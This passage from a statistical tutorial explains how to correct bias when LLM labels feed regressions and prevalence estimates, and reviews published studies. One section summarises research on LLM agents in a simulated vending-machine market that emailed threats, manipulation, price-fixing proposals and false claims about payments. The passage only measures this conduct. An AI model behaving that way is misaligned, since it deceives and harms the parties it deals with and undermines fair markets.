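| LLM's raw share | 9.8% | 15.2% | 5.4 points |
| LLM's average error | −0.2 points | +5.2 points | 5.4 points |

With a single yes-or-no predictor, the regression coefficient is the difference between the two shares. The LLM labels therefore give a coefficient of 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 5.8, even though the true difference is zero. The LLM's sensitivity and specificity over the whole corpus are still 0.80 and 0.95, so this error can't be detected from those two figures.

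Ludwig and colleagues state that, in general, the coefficient from LLM labels equals the coefficient from human labels plus the coefficient from regressing the LLM's error (LLM label minus human label) on the same predictors. The bias therefore depends on whether the errors vary with the predictors. Ludwig and colleagues also prove that raw LLM labels avoid bias in every possible regression only if the LLM reproduces the human measurement on every text. A small maximum error is not enough, because small errors can still correlate with a predictor.

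Error rates that are the same in both groups shrink a real difference but can't create a false one. Suppose people would flag 8% of the younger users' logs and 12% of the older users'. If the LLM has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 in both groups, the raw shares differ by 3 points instead of 4, because the LLM's errors multiply the true difference by Youden's J, which is 0.75 here.

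### Subtracting the bias from a coefficient

The rule leads directly to a correction, which applies the plain prediction-powered idea to a regression:

1. Regress the LLM labels on the predictors, using the logs without human labels.
2. In a random human-labelled subsample, regress the LLM's error on the same predictors.
3. Subtract the second set of coefficients from the first.
4. For the interval, bootstrap the two sets of logs separately and repeat steps 1 to 3 on each pair of resamples.

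Suppose the subsample of 1,000 logs has 500 from each age group. The LLM makes 10 misses in each group, but 9 false alarms among the younger users' logs and 36 among the older users'. Its average error differs by 5.4 points between the groups, so the corrected difference is zero, plus or minus 3.2 points. The human labels alone would give plus or minus 3.7. Both margins are about twice as wide as those for the overall share, because each group has only half the labels and the difference combines the sampling errors of two shares.

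Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained people had sorted by policy topic. They regressed the topic on a feature such as the sponsor's party. For each of 1,000 simulated datasets, they drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels of 250. They repeated this for many combinations of topic, feature and prompt. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the coefficient from the human labels.

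| LLM | Raw labels, median combination | Raw labels, 5th percentile | Corrected, median combination | Corrected, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

For the typical regression, raw labels from GPT-4o did about as well as corrected ones. But in some regressions the raw labels did far worse, and a researcher without human labels can't tell which. The corrected coefficients also had a lower average squared error than coefficients from the 250 human labels alone.

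Correction also gives researchers less to gain from trying many LLMs and prompts until one gives a convenient result, because after correction every LLM and prompt estimates the same quantity.

### When the label is a predictor

Suppose conversations that request medical advice last 15 minutes on average and all others last 10. Of the conversations the LLM flags, 64% really do request medical advice, compared with 2.3% of the rest. If the LLM's mistakes are unrelated to length, flagged conversations average 13.2 minutes and unflagged ones 10.1. The regression gives a difference of 3.1 minutes instead of 5, because each group contains some conversations that belong in the other.

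The mistakes may well be related to length, since a long conversation has more chances to mention a doctor. If the false alarms average 18 minutes, the measured difference rises to 6.4 minutes, which is too large. In the formula from Ludwig and colleagues, the measured coefficient equals the true coefficient times a factor for the mixing (0.62 here), plus a term for any link between the LLM label and whatever else affects the outcome. The common advice that measurement error only weakens a relationship is therefore unreliable for LLM labels.

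In their second experiment, Ludwig and colleagues had five LLMs, with nine prompts each, label financial headlines from 2019 as positive, negative or neutral for a company, then used the labels as predictors of its stock return. For five-day returns, the coefficient on a positive label ranged from −1.8 at the 5th percentile of the model-prompt combinations to 0.5 at the 95th. They advise against using the disagreement between prompts to model the labelling errors without human labels, because standard models need independent errors and LLMs with overlapping training data tend to make the same errors.

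### Bootstraps that redraw the labels

The correction above requires human labels for items whose outcome and other predictors the researcher also knows. Sometimes researchers have only the error rates from a separate dataset. For example, a study of charitable giving inferred donors' race from their names and measured the method's accuracy on voter records, which don't include donations.

*Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) examines whether a bootstrap can correct this bias. An ordinary bootstrap can't, because its resamples reuse the LLM labels unchanged and centre on the biased estimate, as they do for shares.

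The fixed-label bootstrap treats the LLM labels as the truth and generates new outcomes from them. It then corrupts the labels at the measured error rates and reruns the regression on the corrupted labels. The average shift in the coefficient is an estimate of the bias.

This method can create a false positive only where the LLM's label was 0, and a miss only where it was 1. For example, if remote jobs cluster in a few occupations, nearly all the artificial misses fall there. Christensen and colleagues assume instead that real errors are unrelated to the other predictors across the whole dataset. The two patterns produce the same bias only if the true label is unrelated to those predictors. This is a strong condition, since researchers usually include predictors because they expect a relationship.

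The coupled-label bootstrap removes this condition by drawing a "true" label and an LLM label together for each item. The next table uses figures from the paper's application, in which a small language model labelled job postings as remote or not. The model labelled 2.4% of postings as remote, and false positives and false negatives each made up 0.9% of all postings.

| Drawn true label | Drawn LLM label | Probability if the original label is "remote" | Probability if it is "not remote" |
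|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Remote | 61.6% | 0.02% |
| Remote | Not remote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Not remote | Remote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Not remote | Not remote | 36.6% | 98.2% |

The two middle rows are the errors. Their probabilities are the same in both columns, so an artificial error is equally likely in every posting, whatever its label or occupation. The full procedure is:

1. Regress the outcome on the LLM labels and other predictors. Keep the coefficients and the residuals, which are the parts of the outcomes that the regression leaves unexplained.
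2. Draw a pair of labels for every item from the table.
3. Generate a new outcome from the drawn true label and the coefficients, and add the item's residual multiplied by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Regress the new outcomes on the drawn LLM labels, and record how far the coefficient lies from the original one.
5. Repeat many times. Subtract the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of these differences from the original coefficient to get the 95% interval.

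Step 5 both shifts the interval and sets its width. If the drawn errors lower the coefficient by 0.2 on average, the interval shifts up by 0.2.

Two adjustments improve the results in samples of realistic size. The first accounts for uncertainty in the error rates, which are estimated from a limited number of checked items. At the start of each pass, the computer draws new rates from a binomial distribution and uses them for every item in that pass. The second, a rotation, matters when the label is rare. A regression coefficient depends on how much the predictors vary, and the drawn labels can vary noticeably more or less than the original ones, which shifts all the resampled coefficients. The rotation rescales the differences in step 4 to what they would be if the predictors varied as they do in the original data.

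Christensen and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets of 8,000 items each, with 707 further items for estimating the error rates. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals when the true label is 1 for half of the items. Each column is for a different false positive rate, which equals the rate of misses.

| Method | 0.6% errors | 1.1% errors | 1.7% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 15.5% | 0% | 0% |
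| Fixed-label bootstrap | 73.2% | 69.5% | 70.8% |
| Coupled-label bootstrap | 85.1% | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| Coupled-label with both adjustments | 94.5% | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Earlier correction by formula | 93.8% | 93.8% | 92.3% |

With 32,000 items and the smallest errors, coverage of the fixed-label bootstrap fell to 64.9%, as expected, because the method centres on the wrong value. The paper describes the adjusted coupled-label bootstrap as preferable in all situations. This goes a little beyond its results, because when only 5% of true labels were 1 and errors were highest, that bootstrap had 79.4% coverage, compared with 84.6% for the formula.

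In the application, the researchers regressed the logarithm of the posted wage on remote status for 16,315 jobs in hotels and restaurants in San Diego. The ordinary coefficient was 0.65, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.70. The adjusted bootstrap gave 0.90, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.06. The adjustment raises the estimated wage premium for remote jobs from about 91% to about 146%. The error rate was only 0.9%, but because just 2.4% of postings had the label "remote", more than a third of those labels were wrong.

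Which bootstrap is right depends on what we assume about the errors. If the LLM's sensitivity and specificity were the same for all kinds of postings, false positives would be more common wherever true negatives are more common. The fixed-label bootstrap reproduces this pattern, and the coupled-label version would misjudge the bias. Neither version can handle error rates that differ by age group, as in the chat-log example, because a table of error rates alone contains no information about age. The theory also assumes that errors are rare, but false positives make up 4.5% of all items in the chat logs, well above any rate in the simulations.

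### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers can avoid these assumptions by having people label a random sample of the corpus itself. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) develops a general method for such regressions, called design-based supervised learning (DSL). DSL replaces each missing human label with a number, the pseudo-outcome, that is correct on average over repeated draws of the human-labelled subsample.

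1. Choose a probability π above zero for each log, draw the logs for human coding with those probabilities, and record them.
2. Use the coded logs to train a model that predicts the human label from the LLM label and other known features. As in the version of PPBoot that trains its own models, predict each part of the coded logs with a model trained on the other parts.
3. For a log that nobody coded, the pseudo-outcome is the prediction. For a coded log, it is the prediction plus (human label − prediction)/π.
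4. Regress the pseudo-outcomes on the predictors of interest.

Dividing by π, the same correction that confidence-driven inference uses, makes each log's pseudo-outcome average out to its human label. The method is named for the source of this guarantee, which is that the researcher designed the draw and so knows π. The guarantee holds however poor the predictions are, but better predictions make the estimate more precise. In the chat-log example, a prediction model that also uses the age group would narrow the margin around the difference between the groups from 3.2 points to about 2.7.

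*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* reports low bias and coverage close to the intended level in tests on 18 classification tasks. The method depends on accurate human labels, a weakness that Chew and Williams address with their expert adjudicator. The original version handles labels used as outcomes. According to Fang and colleagues, the R packages dsl and pspa can also correct predictors, while ipd corrects only outcomes.

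### How often LLM labels change a conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often regressions on LLM labels lead to the wrong conclusion. The title refers to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including party manifestos, tweets and survey answers. Eighteen LLMs labelled the texts at temperature zero with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The LLMs came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, plus GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category was more common in one of two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They ran a regression for each hypothesis with human labels and with LLM labels, and compared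 the results at the 5% significance level.

| LLM | False positives | Missed effects | Wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 27% | 32% | 4% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 35% | 5% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |

The first column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover those where they did. The overall risk is half the sum of the three. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant result in the right direction, the size of the difference was off by 40% on average.

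Researchers could often get the result they wanted by choosing which LLM and prompt to use. At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses that had none, and at least one reversed the difference for 68% of the hypotheses that had one. Even with only the seven best LLMs to choose from, researchers could get false positives for 70% of the hypotheses.

Higher accuracy reduced the risk only to a limited extent. On one task, labels with an F1 of 93% still had a 50% risk. Results with p-values near 0.05 were the least reliable, but errors also occurred far from that threshold. Agreement among human coders did not predict the risk.

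These rates use the results from human labels as the reference, but those results are themselves estimates. When the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the LLM labels 0.04, the study counts a false positive even though the two results hardly differ. About half of the groupings came from keywords in the texts. The LLM reads those keywords too, so its errors may differ more between such groups than between, say, male and female authors. The LLMs date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, although going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk for Llama by only five points.

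Baumann and colleagues then tried 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Replacing LLM labels with human ones where available left the false positive rate at 30% or more. Confidence-driven inference brought it down to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it substantially. But the corrected regressions missed real effects more often than simple replacement did, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels without any LLM had the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

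This seems to conflict with the Congress experiment, in which correction always beat human labels alone, but the two studies used different measures (squared error and significance) and different labelling tasks. Some tasks in the larger study were very hard for the LLMs. As with shares, poor labels add little to a human-labelled subsample and can make a corrected estimate less precise. The rise in missed effects is also less worrying because an uncorrected regression finds more real effects partly by having intervals that are too narrow. Those narrow intervals are also why it finds so many false effects. A corrected interval that includes zero may just show that 100 labels are too few to tell whether there is an effect.

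### Reusing error rates across groups or models

Human labels for every group are expensive, so it is tempting to measure the LLM's error rates once and apply them everywhere. Fiedler studied this for LLM judges that compare two other models. If both models share one set of error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula simplifies, because specificity cancels out:

corrected difference = raw difference / J.

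When the error rates are the same across groups, dividing by J undoes the shrinkage described above. When they differ, it also enlarges the false part of the difference. In the chat-log example, correcting with pooled error rates and a J of 0.75 makes the result worse, turning the false difference of 5.4 points between age groups into 5.4/0.75 = 7.2 points.

Fiedler found an example in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the biology questions. Mistral Large judged whether their reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing which answer they had chosen. Fiedler used a random third of the questions to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to compare the models. Gemma's true accuracy was higher than Qwen's by 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points.

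| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen's answers only | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, same number of labels as the second row | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, twice as many labels | +0.142 | +0.090 to +0.195 |

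The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead. Applying Qwen's error rates to both models makes the error larger. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers, and dividing the raw difference of −0.127 by 0.38 gives about −0.33, with an interval far from zero.

Fiedler derives the bias for the model whose own error rates the researcher didn't measure. If θ is its true accuracy, and ΔSe and ΔSp are its sensitivity and specificity minus those of the other model, the bias is

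[θ × ΔSe − (1 − θ) × ΔSp]/J.

For Gemma this gives (0.766 × (−0.242) + 0.234 × 0.047)/0.382, or about −46 points, which is most of the actual error of −52 points. A low J harms any estimator that shares error rates, because it must then use Rogan-Gladen's weight of 1/J.

To check whether the judge treats the models alike, Fiedler proposes estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference, ΔJ, with an interval. In biology, ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, a clear sign that the judge treated the models differently. The check needs human labels for both models, so it removes much of the saving from sharing, at least until the researcher has established that the judge treats them alike.

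An interval that includes zero does not prove that sharing error rates is safe. On the maths questions, the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.25 to 0.02, yet shared error rates gave an estimated difference of −0.089 between the models, with an interval that excluded zero, when the true difference was only 0.003. The check can also miss a real difference in error rates when a category is rare. In the chat-log example, J is 0.78 for younger users and 0.72 for older ones. With 500 coded logs per group, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.10 to 0.22, because each group has only 50 positives for estimating sensitivity. The difference in specificity is also 0.06, but its margin is only about 0.03, so comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would detect it.

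The tuned prediction-powered estimator, with separate human labels for each model, was the most reliable method in the study. In maths, its intervals contained the true difference with both judges that Fiedler tried. In biology, its estimates had the right direction but overstated the difference, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. All four intervals relied on the same random third of the questions, about 240, so one unlucky draw could explain much of the error. The method still needs a good judge and new human labels for every model in the comparison.

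A raw comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's verdicts overestimated both models' accuracy by about 39 points. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the raw difference of 0.025 was almost equal to the true difference of 0.026. A reader could not have told from the raw difference alone how poor the verdicts were.

Fiedler ends with a reporting checklist, which applies equally well to comparisons between groups of documents:

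1. State the target quantity, whether the figure is corrected, and by which method.
2. Treat the estimate for one model and the comparison of two as separate tasks.
3. Say whether the models share error rates, justify it if they do, and give the number of human labels.
4. Report intervals and the sources of randomness they cover. If both models answered the same questions, keep their answers together when resampling.
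5. Report sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For comparisons, report ΔJ with an interval.
7. If these checks look bad, make a weaker claim. Don't pick the estimator with the most favourable result.

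## Three published studies checked step by step

Three studies from 2026 compute bootstrap intervals for figures based on LLM labels. Fiedler's reporting checklist includes the target quantity and the sources of randomness that an interval covers. Both depend on what the researchers resampled and what they held fixed.

### Signs of vulnerability in UK police logs

The first study used 2,977 anonymised incident logs from one UK police force to estimate how often incidents involve people who are mentally ill, misuse drugs, depend on alcohol or are homeless. The researchers adapted a method that Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025) had tested on Boston police reports in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*. The logs could not leave a secure computer, so the researchers used a small open-weight LLM with 8 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned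 on the Boston reports.

1. They split the 576 logs of more than 400 words into shorter pieces, which gave 3,850 segments in all.
2. The LLM labelled each segment five times for each of the four problems, a total of 77,000 labels. In each run it first picked out up to two relevant quotes, then rated the evidence as none, weak, moderate or strong.
3. The ratings of weak and moderate changed too much between runs to be useful, so the researchers reduced the five votes to three labels. A segment counted as "no evidence" with at least three votes for none and fewer than two for strong, and as "strong evidence" in the reverse case. Everything else was "uncertain".
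4. One person reviewed 250 segments for all four problems. For each label, the reviewer could agree, upgrade it, downgrade it, or mark the LLM's evidence as irrelevant.
5. The computer drew 250 reviewed segments with replacement and calculated how often the reviewer had changed each label. It relabelled all 3,850 segments at those rates and gave each incident the strongest label of any of its segments. It did this 10,000 times. The median is the corrected share, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

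| Incidents with any evidence | Raw share | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4% to 26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3% to 10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1% to 4.0% |

All four shares fell because the LLM found evidence too readily. It treated hospital visits as signs of mental illness and nights in a hotel as homelessness. Of the 50 reviewed segments labeled "uncertain" for homelessness, the reviewer downgraded 23 and rejected the evidence in another 20.

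The target is the share of these logs in which the reviewer would find evidence of mental ill health. This differs from the share of incidents that involved a mentally ill person, because an officer may not have recorded the illness or the anonymisation may have removed the mention of it. Control room staff had flagged 358 incidents (12%) for mental ill health. The LLM found no evidence in 121 of those, and strong evidence in 220 incidents without a flag. The researchers concluded that the flags recorded something different and did not use them to check the LLM.

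### What five upgrades add

The correction works like the stratified estimate described earlier, with the LLM's three labels as strata. For mental ill health, calculating with whole incidents gives a result close to the published one.

| LLM label | Incidents | Reviewed segments | Segments with evidence after review | Incidents after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 361 | 57 | 57 (100%) | 361 |
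| Uncertain | 515 | 62 | 25 (40%) | 208 |
| No evidence | 2,101 | 131 | 5 (3.8%) | 80 |
| Total | 2,977 | 250 | 87 | 649 |

The corrected total is 649 incidents, or 21.8%, compared with the published 682, or 22.9%. Each reviewed "no evidence" segment stands for 16 incidents, or half a percentage point, so the five that the reviewer upgraded account for about 80 of the 649. Without these upgrades, the corrected share would be between 19% and 20%.

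The five upgrades also account for much of the width of the interval. The rate of 5 in 131 has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, or 35 incidents when applied to 2,101. The rate for "uncertain" segments adds a standard error of 32 incidents. Together they give a margin of about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.7 in the published interval. The "no evidence" group accounts for slightly more than half of the combined variance. A Wilson interval for 5 out of 131 runs from 1.6% to 8.6%, or from 34 to 181 incidents.

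The published figure for strong evidence, 17.1% with an interval from 15.1% to 19.3%, does not have this weakness. It depends mainly on the 16 segments that the reviewer upgraded from "uncertain" to "strong". The published totals imply that each upgrade moved a segment up by one step, so the five upgrades went to "uncertain" and do not count towards this figure.

For homelessness, the reviewer upgraded none of the 171 "no evidence" segments, so none of the 10,000 passes could contain an upgrade. But zero out of 171 is compatible with an upgrade rate of up to 2.2%, the upper limit of the Wilson interval. At that rate, 59 of the 2,687 incidents without evidence would be upgraded, raising the corrected share from 2.9% to 4.9%, above the published interval's upper end of 4.0%. The true number of missed cases is probably well below 59, because most of the 171 segments showed signs of another problem,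 and missed homelessness is likely to be more common in such segments, but the published upper end is still too low.

### How the study chose segments for review

The 250 segments were not a random sample. The researchers chose 40 with only "none" votes on all four problems, about 25 per problem with four or five "strong" votes, and the rest from the "uncertain" label. They drew at random within these groups and added segments where the numbers looked small.

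Choosing different numbers from each label does no harm, as in any stratified sample. For mental ill health, the numbers were close to the best split of about 150 "no evidence" and 100 "uncertain" segments, which would have reduced the margin from about 3.1 to 2.7 points.

The way they chose segments within a label overrepresented those with possible signs of drugs, drink or homelessness. Of the 131 reviewed segments without evidence of mental ill health, only 40 came from the group with no evidence of anything. The other 91 (69%) were included because the LLM had found possible signs of drugs, drink or homelessness. In the full set, at most 49% of the 2,101 incidents could have had such signs, and the real figure is probably nearer a third.

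Police logs about drug users may well mention mental illness more often than other logs, which would also give the LLM more mentions to miss. If a third of the 2,101 incidents had signs of another problem and all five upgrades came from the 91 segments, the upgrades would add about 38 incidents instead of 80, and the corrected share would drop to about 21.5%. If all five came from the other 40 segments, which is less likely, they would add about 175 incidents and the share would rise to about 26%. The published counts combine the two groups, so readers can't reweight them.

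Segments with four votes for "none" and one for "weak" evidence of mental ill health could not be selected, and neither could those with only three votes for "strong", unless they qualified for selection because of another problem. The perfect agreement on 57 "strong" segments therefore comes mostly from cases where the LLM was most consistent, and it may overstate agreement on the rest.

### How the reviewer read them

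The reviewer judged each segment against the LLM's label instead of labelling it independently. This probably hid few false alarms, because the reviewer overruled the LLM on 43 of 50 "uncertain" labels for homelessness. Missed evidence was harder to catch. The reviewer could check a positive label against the quotes the LLM had picked out, but a "no evidence" label came with no quotes, so the reviewer had to search the text for mentions the LLM had overlooked. If the reviewer missed as many cases as they found, the corrected share for mental ill health would rise by another 2.7 percentage points.

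The study had no second reviewer. The researchers argue that another person would be unlikely to have reached a different conclusion, because most of the errors were obvious and nearly all went in one direction. This argument is convincing for homelessness, but for mental ill health, 21 of the 58 corrections were upgrades, and the overall share depends on both kinds of correction.

### Segments, runs and incidents in the bootstrap

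The bootstrap resampled segments, although the published figure counts incidents. Segments from the same log are not independent, but this has little effect on the interval here because few of the reviewed segments can have shared a log. About four in five logs have only one segment, and the reviewer saw only 250 of the 3,850 segments.

The relabelling step has a larger effect. It treats each segment of a log as a separate chance to find evidence. With an upgrade rate of 3.8%, a log with five "no evidence" segments has an 18% chance of gaining evidence in each pass, and the longest log, with 14 segments, would have a 42% chance. Missed mentions probably cluster in the same logs, so separate draws spread them over too many incidents. This explains most of the gap between 649 and 682 incidents and could make the corrected share up to about one point too high.

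The study kept the labels from the five runs fixed in every pass. The LLM was often inconsistent when it found evidence. All five runs agreed on only about half to two-thirds of the segments that a majority of runs labeled "strong". Even so, rerunning the LLM would hardly change the corrected total. If 300 incidents were equally likely to come out as "no evidence" or "uncertain", the total would vary across reruns with a standard deviation of only about three incidents.

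The incidents were fixed too, so the interval describes these 2,977 logs. Treating them as a random sample of similar incidents would only increase the margin for mental ill health from 3.7 to about 3.9 points. Doing so would not make the result apply to other police forces or other times of year.

If a person had labelled a simple random sample of 250 incidents without an LLM, the margin would have been about 5 points. Using the LLM therefore made the estimate noticeably more precise, but it required assumptions about the reviewed segments. Drawing the segments at random within each label would have made those assumptions unnecessary.

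### Misaligned emails between AI agents

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between LLMs that ran competing vending machine businesses in a simulation. The emails came from 20 runs. Each run lasted one simulated year and usually had four LLMs, each with its own business and bank balance. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to fix prices, or a false factual claim.

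Claude Sonnet 4.6 first labelled each email from its text, then extracted factual claims, such as that the sender had made a payment. A program checked these claims against the simulator's records. An email with a false claim counted as misaligned, whatever its first label. In the final labels, 325 emails (12.58%) were misaligned, with a 95% interval from 8.88% to 16.61%.

The interval comes from a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole runs. This suits the data because an LLM that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Treating the emails as independent would have given an interval of about 11.3% to 13.9%, a third of the published width. The 2,583 emails estimate this rate only about as precisely as 280 independent emails would.

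The interval is probably still a little narrow, because a percentile interval from 20 clusters is about 9% too narrow, as calculated earlier. The margin should be about 4.2 points instead of 3.9. The runs also came in rounds, typically of four runs, and each round had a fixed line-up of LLMs. Rates for individual LLMs varied from 3.5% to 38.1%, so the line-up strongly affects the overall rate. Resampling runs is reasonable for a claim about similar runs with these LLMs. For a claim about other line-ups, the independent units are the rounds. There are only about five of them, and a percentile interval from so few is more than a third too narrow.

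### The error that the email interval leaves out

The bootstrap reuses the stored labels, so it doesn't account for the judge's errors. Li and colleagues report these separately, using 50 emails that the codebook's author also labelled. Agreement was 92%, with a specificity of 0.977 and a sensitivity of 0.571. These figures imply that the codebook's author marked seven of the 50 emails as misaligned and the judge found four of them. The Wilson interval for sensitivity runs from 25% to 84%.

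Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to these error rates gives a corrected share of 18.7%, with an interval from 6.7% to 55.7%. Li and colleagues treat this as a check on the first, text-based stage, not as a corrected headline figure. This matters because the author labelled the emails from their text, but about 65% of the emails in the final count were included because of false claims. The program marked seven of the 50 validation emails as containing false claims, and none of those could be recognised from the text alone, so the author's labels can't be used to check the final label in such cases. A separate check of the extracted claims found 40 of 46 correct.

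The codebook's author is also likely to agree with the LLM more than another coder would, as in the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues.

Agreement between judges is stronger evidence of stability than of accuracy. The full process put the share of misaligned emails at 11.54% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 10.38% with GPT-5.6 Terra, and two passes of Claude Sonnet 4.6 over 200 emails agreed on every one. But all three LLMs gave the same labels on the 50 validation emails, so they missed the same three misaligned emails. The definition affects the share more than the choice of judge does. The share is 4.41% if false factual claims are excluded and 16.57% if every email flagged by any of the three judges is counted.

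More human labels would have made the corrected interval much narrower. If the rough error rates are right, a random sample of about 75 flagged and 425 unflagged emails would give a margin of error of about 2.6 points for this set of emails. The coders would need the simulator's records as well as the text.

### The AuAu benchmark

Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) built *AuAu*, a benchmark that measures how often LLMs give authoritarian answers. In one test, 17 LLMs responded in their own words to 354 statements from 15 psychological questionnaires, ten times each. An answer counted as authoritarian only if three other LLMs all judged it to be. In a more realistic test, the LLMs carried out 1,000 writing tasks on political topics, and a single judge looked for authoritarian views in what they wrote.

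The benchmark corrects both results with the Rogan-Gladen formula. For the open answers, the judges' error rates come from 200 responses that two people labelled. The judges flagged 38% of the authoritarian answers and 3% of the others, for a Youden's J of 0.35.

Each bootstrap pass resamples the ten answers to each statement, to show how much the LLM's answers vary, and resamples the human-labelled responses to recalculate the error rates. Einwiller and colleagues rightly keep the statements fixed, because they want to measure responses to these questionnaires, which other researchers had validated as complete sets. In the realistic test they rightly resample the tasks, because those are a sample from a larger collection.

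Including that error makes the intervals much wider. For DeepSeek V3.2, the corrected share is 16.7%, with an interval from 7.4% to 35.7%. Resampling only the answers would have given a margin of about three points. For the Russian model GigaChat, the judges flagged roughly 31% of the answers, and the correction raises that share to 79.0%, with an interval from 51.6% to 100%. These intervals are wide because J is low and the error rates come from only 200 responses.

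Individual judges had false alarm rates of 7% to 12% and J values of 0.40 to 0.49. Requiring all three judges to agree lowered both. For LLMs with a high share of authoritarian answers, a single judge would probably have given a narrower interval. The researchers chose this combination using the same 200 responses from which they estimated its error rates, so the rates may be slightly too favourable.

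### Rare answers and shared error rates

In the realistic test, corrected shares were mostly between 1% and 8%. Einwiller and colleagues had trained the LLM judge on four-fifths of 296 human-labelled responses, which left about 59 for measuring its error rates. About 18 of those were authoritarian. The judge correctly identified 58% of the authoritarian responses, and its false alarm rate rounded to zero after weighting.

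A corrected share of 1% means that the judge flagged about 0.6% of the responses. If the judge's false alarm rate were really 0.5%, most of those flags would be wrong and the corrected share would be about 0.1%. The highest share, 7.7%, would fall only to about 7%. Fifty-nine responses are far too few to distinguish a false alarm rate of 0.5% from zero. The test can therefore identify the worst models, but it provides little information about the differences between the best ones.

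The benchmark applies one set of error rates to all 17 LLMs. If the judges are equally accurate for every model, an error in those rates moves all the corrected shares in the same direction, so two models' intervals can overlap even when it is clear from the data which one gives more authoritarian answers. If the judges' accuracy varies between models, the ranking itself may be wrong, as in Fiedler's comparison, and the intervals don't account for this.

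The intervals are also calculated as if the human labels were correct. In a pilot for the realistic test, the two annotators agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure like kappa) between 0.23 and 0.37. They discussed their differences and tightened the instructions. In the next round, one annotator's labels matched the agreed labels well, with an alpha between 0.65 and 0.86, and that annotator labelled the remaining responses alone. Einwiller and colleagues acknowledge that annotators from another culture might have judged the responses differently.

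### The three intervals compared

| | Police logs | Li and colleagues | Einwiller and colleagues, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target that the interval fits | Share of these logs in which the reviewer would find evidence | Share of emails that the LLM would flag in similar runs | Share of authoritarian answers to these 354 statements |
| What the bootstrap redraws | 250 reviewed segments | 20 whole runs | Ten answers per statement and 200 human-labelled responses |
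| Does it include the LLM's labelling error? | Yes, if the reviewed segments are typical of their label | No | Yes, if the judges are equally accurate for every model |
| Main uncertainty left out | Non-random choice of segments, and a single reviewer | Missed and wrongly flagged emails | Differences in the judges' accuracy between models, and errors in the human labels |
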